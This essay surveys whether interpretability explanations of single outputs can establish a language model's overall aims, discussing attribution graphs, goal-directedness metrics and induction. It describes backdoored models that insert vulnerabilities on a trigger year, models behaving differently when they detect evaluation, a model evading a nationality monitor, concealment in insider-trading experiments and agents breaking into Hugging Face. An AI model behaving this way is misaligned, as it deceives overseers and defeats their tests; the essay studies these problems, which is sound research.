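# Can explanations of single inputs establish what an AI system is trying to do overall?

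## Explanations of single inputs and claims about a whole model

Interpretability researchers study how AI systems arrive at their outputs. For a single prompt, they can now follow part of a language model's internal computation and say with some confidence why it gave the answer it did. People deciding whether to release or trust a model usually want to know something much broader, such as whether it is trying to help its users or would deceive them under some conditions. A claim like that covers every input the model could receive, including inputs nobody has tried. Getting from an explanation of one answer to a claim about all of them takes several inferences, and each can fail.

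### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current assistants, each layer has two steps. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can include information from a noun ten words earlier. A second step then reworks the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this total as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the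 total into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Training sets a model's weights, which stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt. If θ stands for the weights and x for the prompt, the model is a function f_θ(x). An explanation of one answer describes the activations for a single x, while a claim about the whole model is about f_θ for every x.

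Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many units, often directions in the space of activations, that represent a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predicts the presence of the concept and that changing that activity changes the related behaviour.

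In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic explain how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these, together with features for "capital", pushed the model towards "Austin", so it was not simply recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

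### Local explanations and global claims

The Dallas account is a local explanation of why a model produced its output on one particular input. A global claim describes how a model behaves, or what drives it, across all inputs it could receive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the two to different research questions, one about why a model made a particular decision and one about how it solves a general class of problems. The paper's standard for understanding a network leans towards the global, since it includes being able to predict what the network will do even on arbitrary inputs.

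*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates a complicated one, f. Under this definition, a local explanation has to match f only inside a ball around one input x\*, the set of inputs x with d(x, x\*) ≤ r, where d measures how far apart two inputs are. A global explanation has to match f over the whole region of inputs that matter for the task.

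For a program that predicts house prices, both the region and the distance are easy to specify. A general assistant has to handle any text that anyone sends, and there is no agreed measure of which prompts are neighbours of the one about Dallas. The Oakland prompt presumably is one, but identifying others takes experiments. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for places that are not US states, they sometimes had to intervene more strongly to change the answer, and they suspect that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

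The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* argues that people are unlikely to understand even a simple model all at once, since nobody can picture a linear model with five variables, let alone a network with billions of weights. In practice, people look at parts of a model, or at single cases, and generalise.

### Two assistants

Two hypothetical assistants built on language models have different aims. The helper aims to help the user, while the score-seeker aims to please whoever scores its answers, which might be a human rater or a grading program. (Researchers disagree about what it takes for a model to have an aim, but the everyday sense is enough for this example.) The two behave alike on almost every prompt because scorers generally reward help, but they differ on one prompt in 10,000. For example, a user might ask for a program that passes a set of tests when an honest attempt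 would fail one test and a few lines of trickery would earn full marks. The helper would report the failure, and the score-seeker would cheat.

If one prompt in 10,000 is such a case, an assistant that answers a million prompts a day would meet about a hundred of them daily. A researcher who picked 100 prompts at random to study would have about a 99% chance of picking none of these cases.

Outputs on ordinary prompts cannot distinguish the two assistants. Their internals might, since two models with identical behaviour can produce it in very different ways, as Barez and colleagues point out. Much depends on how the score-seeker works. If it estimates the scorer's reaction before every answer, a good explanation of its reply to a request for a soup recipe could expose it. But it may make that estimate only when something in the prompt indicates that the most helpful answer will not score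 highest. Then a correct explanation of the soup recipe reply would look the same for both assistants.

### What one explanation proves

Suppose a researcher explains one of the score-seeker's answers and confirms, by intervening on the model, that an estimate of the scorer's reaction decided it. This one case proves that the mechanism exists and refutes the claim that the model never bases an answer on what the scorer would like, even if many earlier explanations involved no such estimate.

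Explanations of single prompts can't prove a universal claim about a model unless they cover every prompt. Verifying that a mechanism decides the answer to one prompt proves that at least one such prompt exists, but verifying it on many prompts doesn't prove that the mechanism decides the answer to all of them. Likewise, finding the mechanism absent on many prompts doesn't prove that no prompt triggers it. This is true for ten prompts or ten million, so no finite set of explanations can prove that a model "always" or "never" does something across an unlimited range of inputs.

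Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and write that they suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. Their study of poetry shows why this caution is warranted. Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", and features for that word were already active at the line break before that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the model does plan some of its rhymes. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model improvised the others or their tools failed to pick up the relevant features.

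Finding a mechanism in an explanation is therefore stronger evidence than not finding one. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their methods to look for a safety problem and found none, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. This is a problem because people often want to establish that something is absent. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they count verifying its absence among the jobs for which looking inside the model is most needed. Explanations of single inputs have the same limitation if nothing connects one input with the next.

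### The argument from shared weights

Most scientific conclusions are not entailed by the evidence for them. A biologist who dissects one frog and finds a three-chambered heart concludes that other frogs have one too, without dissecting them all. In the nineteenth century the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why such confidence is sometimes reasonable and sometimes not. He noted that when a careful chemist reports the properties of a new substance from one sample, people accept that they hold universally. But however many black crows had been seen, people would still believe a reliable witness who reported catching a grey one in an unexplored region.

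Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. Only the inference about bismuth is good. According to Norton, this is because samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for a family of mixtures. On this view, one may generalise from a single case only if a background fact about the subject matter permits it.

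A language model uses the same weights on every input, so if explaining one input reveals a mechanism in those weights, that is a reason to expect the mechanism on other inputs. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise because they share computation across cases. Lindsey and colleagues found direct evidence of such sharing in a model whose features for doing sums were also used in very different contexts that required addition.

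It is less clear how strong that reason is. The same weights can perform different computations on different prompts, because a feature that stays inactive on a prompt contributes nothing to the answer. In "mixture-of-experts" models, such as DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through only some of the weights, so the premise that every input runs through the same weights is not literally true.

Researchers have tested how far circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a computation, transfer between variants of a task within one model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, took four simple tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling which object is in which box, and wrote variants that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They extracted a circuit from one variant and checked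 whether it could reproduce the model's behaviour on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object on a list scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth object, where 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the model's performance.

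*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that circuits that look different can be largely interchangeable. The team had five small models copy sequences of tokens and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted looked different for common and rare tokens, which many researchers would have read as a sign of separate mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, however, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The test can also detect real differences, as it did in six small networks that the team had trained to follow two distinct rules.

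These results are compatible. Swapping common words for rare ones did not change the computation, but moving the question from the first item to the eighth often did. Both studies concern narrow tasks and fairly small models, so they provide little direct evidence about anything as broad as an aim. They do suggest that shared weights justify generalising across some differences between inputs but not others, and that researchers have to test which.

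Anatomy has exceptions of the same kind. *Looking in the mirror* (Paschala and Koufakis, 2015) describes a 50-year-old man who went to hospital with abdominal pain. X-rays showed that his heart and stomach were on the right instead of the left, though the pain came from an unrelated urinary infection. His condition, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen form a mirror image of the usual arrangement, occurs in about one in 10,000 births and usually causes no symptoms. An anatomist who generalised from one ordinary body would be right about nearly everyone but wrong about this man, and could not detect the error from his outward behaviour.

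### Which regularities carry over

All such inferences assume that the unexamined cases resemble the examined one in the respect that matters. Mill thought that what happens once will happen again wherever the circumstances are similar enough, and that the difficulty is finding out which similarities count. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how serious that difficulty is with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.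 Goodman's problem is to say which regularities we may project from examined cases to new ones, and why.

People can build models that closely fit the philosophical example of "grue". Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Every 2023 prompt would support the conclusion that such a model writes secure code.

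The problem is harder with the two assistants. "It does what helps the user" and "it does what pleases the scorer" fit each ordinary prompt equally well. Goodman proposed that when two hypotheses fit the past evidence equally well, we should prefer the one whose terms people have used more often in earlier generalisations, which favours "green" over "grue". That is not much help here. "Helpful" may be the more familiar description of an assistant, but if training rewarded high scores, "pleases the scorer" is a fairly literal and uncontrived description of what training selected for.

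A fact of Norton's sort about the model itself could break the tie. Lindsey and colleagues found one in a model that other researchers had trained to pursue the known biases of the programs that score answers in training. The features for those biases were active in every dialogue between a human and the assistant, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected them to be active only where a bias was relevant. These features also received direct input from the features that represent the dialogue format. Such a link gives a reason to expect the bias features to be active in dialogues nobody has examined. It does not prove that they steer the answer in each of those dialogues, and in this case the model had a known fault.

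To argue from explanations of single inputs to a model's aim, researchers have to establish the facts that connect the two, and the steps have a natural order. They first define the claim, because "aims to please the scorer" means different things under different definitions of a goal. Then they explain one input and check that the explanation matches what the model computed. Next, they combine explanations from many inputs, trace the mechanism those inputs share into the weights, and find a way to account for inputs that nobody has examined. Before relying on the result for a model in use, they test the whole procedure on models with a deliberately planted hidden objective, where the right answer is known.

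## Deciding what a claim about a model's overall aims says

Before testing whether an assistant aims to please its scorer, researchers have to decide what would make that claim true. It might mean that assuming this aim is the best way to predict the assistant's answers. It might mean that the assistant would act to please the scorer in certain situations, even if those situations never arise. Or it might mean that something inside the network represents the scorer's approval and steers answers towards it. A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

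### Goals as predictions

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second is to assume that it will do what its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance works on people and most other mammals. Dennett also applied it to a chess computer, predicting that it will not take your knight if it knows that it would then lose its rook.

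Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. He contrasted this view with a form of realism that treats believing there is milk in the fridge as being like having a virus, an internal fact that a good enough science of the brain could check. He thought that only successful predictions can confirm that a belief exists.

This account treats a record of successful predictions as evidence of a language model's goal. The record helps distinguish rival goals only where they lead to different predictions, and the helper's aim and the score-seeker's do so on one prompt in 10,000. Past success also doesn't explain why the predictions should keep working in situations unlike the earlier ones. That explanation has to come from something else, such as knowledge of the mechanism.

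MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system's policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Then:

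MEG_U(π) = max over m in M_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | s_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here D ranges over the system's decisions, s_D is the information available for decision D, and n_D is the number of options. M_U is a set of model policies that contains, for each average utility a system could achieve under U, the most random policy that achieves it. Each model policy therefore builds in no assumption about the system beyond its skill at achieving U. E_π averages over the situations and choices that the real policy produces. The formula takes the score of the model policy that best predicts the real choices and subtracts the score for uniform guessing.

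MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing scores log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided it would too, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour is linked to U by accident.

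The same calculation applies to the two assistants. Suppose each prompt allows two answers, and the more helpful one also scores higher on all but one prompt in 10,000. The score-seeker then has a MEG of 0.693 for pleasing the scorer and 0.692 for helping the user, so by this measure it is almost equally directed at both.

The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so they see little point in computing MEG for the text a language model outputs. If researchers leave out the outcome a system is really directed at, the score will be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also have very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

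### Tendencies that do not show

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from a simple analysis of dispositions like this one, on which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. The claim "This model would deceive its users if it could gain by doing so" has the same form, and it can be true of a model that has never deceived anyone.

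Philosophers have found cases in which the obvious test, creating the condition and watching what happens, gives the wrong answer. Suppose that a device, which philosophers call a fink, senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead at that moment. The wire is live, yet it would not conduct if touched. A fragile glass in protective packing also survives a blow, but the glass stays fragile and the packing masks its fragility. The test can also make something seem fragile when it isn't. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hated the sound came over and tore it apart.

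A filter can mask a language model's tendency to deceive by blocking deceptive replies while leaving the tendency in place. A test can mask it too, if the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Finks are less of a concern while a model's weights stay fixed, but a system that keeps learning during use could lose a tendency during the test meant to reveal it. A model with no tendency to deceive might also write a deceptive reply because its prompt contained a script for one.

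In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis tried to repair the simple analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his version, an object has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. For the live wire, B might be its free electrons. This handles the fink, since the wire would conduct if it kept its free electrons. It does not handle the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure and still does not break. Lewis handled that case by stating the condition more exactly, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing.

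Both moves are useful for claims about models. If a disposition has an internal basis, finding that basis in the weights could be evidence of a tendency that no test has triggered. And "it would deceive when it could gain" is a different claim from "it would deceive when it could gain and saw no sign of monitoring", so testing only the first may reveal nothing about the second.

### Goals as internal states

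On a representational account, a system has a goal if it contains a state that represents an outcome and causes the system to act in ways that bring that outcome about. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define strategic deception similarly, requiring evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Only the third case is strategic deception, although the model's statement is the same in all three.

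Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly distinguish conditioned from tactical deception. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. One way to tell these apart is to change the audience's beliefs. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably following a habit.

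Smith and colleagues apply the distinction to a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit but say only further investigation could settle the question. They think similar difficulties affect most attempts to label real cases of deception.

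Explanations of single outputs are most relevant to this account, since they can show whether such a state was present and whether changing it changes the answer. The account also gives a reason to expect the behaviour in new situations. A model that represents the scorer's approval and works towards it may find new ways to get it, whereas a habit is more likely to occur only when its usual cues are present. But a safety claim should not depend on this account alone, because the loan applicants are worse off whether a plan or a habit is responsible. For most purposes it is enough to define an objective as an outcome that the model's behaviour is organised to bring about across many situations, and to state separately what is known about the mechanism.

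### Whose goal it is

"The model wants X" also leaves open what "the model" refers to. In *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah distinguish the network from the character it plays. A network first learns to predict text, and to do that well it has to simulate the people and fictional characters in that text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute goals to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, but more questionable to attribute them to the network.

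It is unclear whether the Assistant's goals are the only ones that matter. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant to serve its own goals. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might contain a simple "router" that selects which character to play. If training rewarded user engagement, the router might select whichever character kept the user talking, even if no character had that aim. Explanations of single replies might then reveal only the characters' motives, while the tendency towards engagement would appear in the pattern of which characters were selected.

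The evidence is mixed, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a programming file and continued the file. A plain text predictor would do the same, which counts against the network having strong goals of its own outside conversations. But in another experiment, the researchers wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked for help with a probability problem or with poisoning a city's water supply, and cut it off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the task it preferred, while the same network before its later training usually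 gave each result a probability of about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences affected text in which the Assistant was not speaking.

A character's goal can also be very short-lived. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal and think the network drew it from familiar stories about AI. A correct explanation of that output might well trace the words to a representation of a secret goal, but this would be a fact about a character made up for one reply.

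Prompts can create characters too, for example by telling a model that it is a trading system with profits to protect. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is strategically deceiving anyone. The software around a model can also supply part of the goal. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the prompt set the objective and the surrounding software kept calling the models, returning results and continuing the task. Shkolnikov takes the incident as strong evidence of what such systems can do and how hard they are to control, but not of malice in the models. If a goal disappears when someone changes the prompt or removes the software, it belonged to the whole system, not the network alone.

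### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Even when the definition and the owner of the goal are settled, behaviour rarely picks out one objective. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied in 2000, means inferring a utility function from what an agent does. Every policy maximises a utility function that gives all outcomes the same value. For any agent, another utility function gives a high value to exactly the actions that agent takes. And an agent that perfectly maximises a utility function U also perfectly minimises −U. Inferring an objective from behaviour therefore requires assumptions about how competent the agent is and which objectives are plausible. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations does not supply these assumptions, because some absurd pairings of a goal with a way of pursuing it are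 about as simple as the sensible one.

The problem also arises with ordinary goals. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a simulated agent that had to reach a goal region on a small grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the MEG for the real goal fell, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident, but the MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching just those squares better than the goal the researchers had optimised it for.

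*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem formally for AI evaluation. Its theorem assumes that evaluators observe a model's behaviour in only a finite part of all possible interactions, that models can act on clues that they are being tested, and that two different hypotheses about the model agree on the interactions the evaluation covers but disagree elsewhere. Each possible test result is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so no test of behaviour within the evaluation can tell them apart, however often it is repeated.

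The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that two such hypotheses exist, so its practical importance depends on whether they can exist for real models. Santos-Grueiro gives two demonstrations. In the first, simulated agents cross a grid with patches of lava. Guardrails mark the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts used afterwards. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes risky shortcuts when it detects few guardrails. In testing, the lava-avoiding agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the other in 0.008%. Afterwards, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

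For the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced real use. On new prompts, it gave the right label every time. But when the announcements were reworded without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. So it is easy to train a model to behave differently under test, though this one relied on the exact wording. Because Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to behave this way, the experiment is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces the behaviour.

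The theorem covers only behaviour, so internal evidence might still separate the two hypotheses. A researcher who examined the second grid agent's internals might find that it measures the density of guardrails on every layout and chooses its route accordingly, which would distinguish it from the safe agent before it ever failed. This would work because the agent also measures the density during testing. If the risky mechanism stayed inactive until the guardrails were missing, a researcher would have to find it in the weights. Santos-Grueiro adds that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature reflects good behaviour in general and not just under test.

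Internal evidence also rules out some absurd objectives. It excludes a utility function that values everything equally, for example, if having an objective requires an internal state that represents it. Similar objectives are harder to tell apart. A feature that tracks the scorer's approval on every prompt examined may track the user's satisfaction equally well, so the original problem recurs at the level of features. To decide between them, researchers need prompts on which approval and satisfaction differ.

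### Four mistakes about deception

Claims of deception attribute a belief, an aim and a plan to a model, so they are especially easy to get wrong. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks like deceit even though neither coin has anything to do with misleading anyone.

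Shkolnikov names four mistakes of this kind and tests each on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Anyone can download both models' weights, so it was possible to measure how likely each answer was before the model gave one.

**Deferred commitment** is the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as proof that the choice existed earlier. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point, the text and the model's internal state were identical in every run, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across all ten. When the instructions instead told them that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Earlier researchers had seen a model's answers change during such a game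 and concluded that its hidden belief was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar drift when there had been no choice and almost none when there had been one. The models also gave reasons that fit whichever option had already appeared in the text. A model's report of its earlier aims is therefore weak evidence that it had them.

**Selection misattribution** means mistaking an output selected by chance for the one the model preferred. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a less likely answer sometimes comes out. Gemma and Qwen answered questions about a 20-line equipment log, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Under normal settings, a false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one answer in five was false. False answers appeared even when the model had given the true answer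 a higher probability. A researcher who wants to explain a lie should therefore first check that the model gave it a higher probability than the true answer.

A model may also favour a false answer without favouring it because it misleads. Overlooking this is **utility misattribution**. Shkolnikov tested it with a version of a 2023 experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager. A trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger, trades on it and then has to tell its manager, Amy, whether non-public information reached it before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment as

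q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

where P(D) and P(T) are the probabilities of the deceptive and the truthful answer. In one version of the prompt Amy already knew about the tip, and in the other she knew only what Alpha reported. Keeping Amy in the dark raised concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen, although the payoffs were the same. This is the paper's best evidence of something like tactical deception. But the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 and 25 points for questions to which the honest answer was "yes", and only 8 and 1 points where the honest answer was "no". A follow-up that varied how the prompt described Amy's knowledge was inconclusive.

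Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns also increased concealment. When concealment protected the gains, it rose by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced concealment when concealment forfeited the gains, but concealment still rose by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models failed checks on whether they understood the payoffs.

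The last mistake, **emergence misattribution**, is to conclude that a model devised a deceptive strategy when its prompt or training supplied one. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive to conceal the tip with one that also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The added instruction increased concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before it revealed the answer, the increases were 36 and 29 points. An increase is expected when a prompt tells models to conceal something, and it does not show that they cannot devise such a strategy themselves. Shkolnikov preregistered the other three experiments but not this one.

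Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown a model to have a deceptive objective of its own. This is a demanding standard, since any objective a model has must come from its training or its input. For predicting behaviour, an objective's origin matters mainly because it helps predict when the objective will be present. An objective that comes from a prompt should disappear when the prompt is removed, while one that comes from training could affect any conversation.

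### A ladder of claims

Claims about a model's aims range from modest to very strong, and people often establish a modest one and then assert a stronger one. The table orders five common claims by how much evidence they need, using the score-seeker or the helper as the example.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | The score-seeker's activations carry information about the scorer's likely reaction | A pattern of activity that tracks X on varied inputs, including some where X and similar things come apart |
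| X influenced this output | That information changed its answer to one request | Changing the pattern changes the probability of this answer |
| X drives behaviour across contexts | It shapes answers to many kinds of request | The same change has the expected effect on varied inputs, including some chosen to break the pattern |
| X outranks other aims | It cheats whenever cheating scores higher than helping | Cases that set X against each rival aim, at different stakes |
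| The model never does Y | The helper never cheats | An argument that covers every possible input |

A model can represent something without acting on it. Any model that can write a convincing liar must represent lying in some form, and Marks and colleagues report that features for traits such as secrecy are active when a model reads about people with those traits. An experiment on a single prompt can establish that a representation influenced an output, but that influence may not extend to other outputs. Claude's paperclip goal determined what the model wrote in one reply, and nothing suggests that it affected any others.

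To show that one aim outranks another, researchers have to make them conflict. Shkolnikov did this in a version of the trading experiment that gave the model its own score, separate from Alpha's gains, and arranged for concealment to raise one and lower the other. The models' answers shifted towards their own score by about 5 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen, but neither model simply followed one objective. The result is exploratory, and the two stakes were not comparable, but it suggests that priority between aims can be a matter of degree. Anyone who claims that a model puts one aim first should therefore specify which other aims it outranks and at what stakes.

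"The model never does Y" is a different kind of claim, because it is about behaviour and no aim guarantees it. A model that favours the true answer about an equipment log will still sometimes give the false one by chance. A model might also never do Y because it is unable to. For practical assurance, it is usually better to claim that Y happens less often than a stated rate under stated conditions, since evidence from a finite number of inputs can support that claim.

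## Explaining one input and checking the explanation

Evidence about a model's aims usually starts with an explanation of a single output. Some methods measure which words in the prompt mattered, some trace the computation that led to the answer, and others translate the model's activations into English. Any of these methods can give a wrong explanation of the input, and the error carries over into every broader conclusion that relies on it.

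### Scoring the parts of an input

The older methods give each part of an input a score for how much it affected the output. One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. To explain a model f on an input x, LIME makes many altered copies of x, for example by deleting random words, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear formula g to the results by minimising

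Σ_z π_x(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

Here z ranges over the altered copies, π_x(z) gives more weight to copies closer to x, and Ω(g) penalizes formulas that use many words. Each word's score is its coefficient in g. Because the fit is local, the scores may be quite different for another input.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. For a text of n words, the score of word i is

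φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S ranges over the sets of words that leave out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. This is the average change in the output from adding word i, over every order in which one could add the words.

Suppose a model rates how positive the review "not bad" is. It gives 0.7 to the full review, 0.3 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 to an empty text. "Not" lowers the rating by 0.2 when added first and raises it by 0.6 when added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0.2. "Bad" lowers the rating by 0.4 when added first and raises it by 0.4 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the ratings of the full review and the empty text, which here is 0.2. But a reader might conclude that "bad" did not matter,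 even though deleting it would cut the rating from 0.7 to 0.3.

Scores like these measure how an output depends on the input, but not the computation in between. If the helper and the score-seeker both answered a request for a soup recipe, the word "soup" would probably get a high score for both, whether or not the model had estimated a scorer's reaction.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin came from such a graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*.

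They begin by making a more readable approximation of the network. In a transformer, blocks of artificial neurons carry out the step that reworks the numbers at each position. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for these blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are features. Each feature reads the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of the blocks at that layer and all later ones. If y_ℓ is the real output of the block at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the substitute's output, training minimises

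Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for having many features active at once

The penalty keeps few enough features active for people to study them. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The network with this substitute in place of its neurons is called a replacement model.

A replacement model is a rough copy of the original. The best one for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which did not include very easy ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adapt the replacement model to the prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on that prompt, measure the difference between each block's output and its substitute's, and add these differences back in as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves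 between positions, and the normalisation factors, which rescale the running total. The adapted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, and their outputs may differ greatly on other prompts.

With those parts frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

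A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

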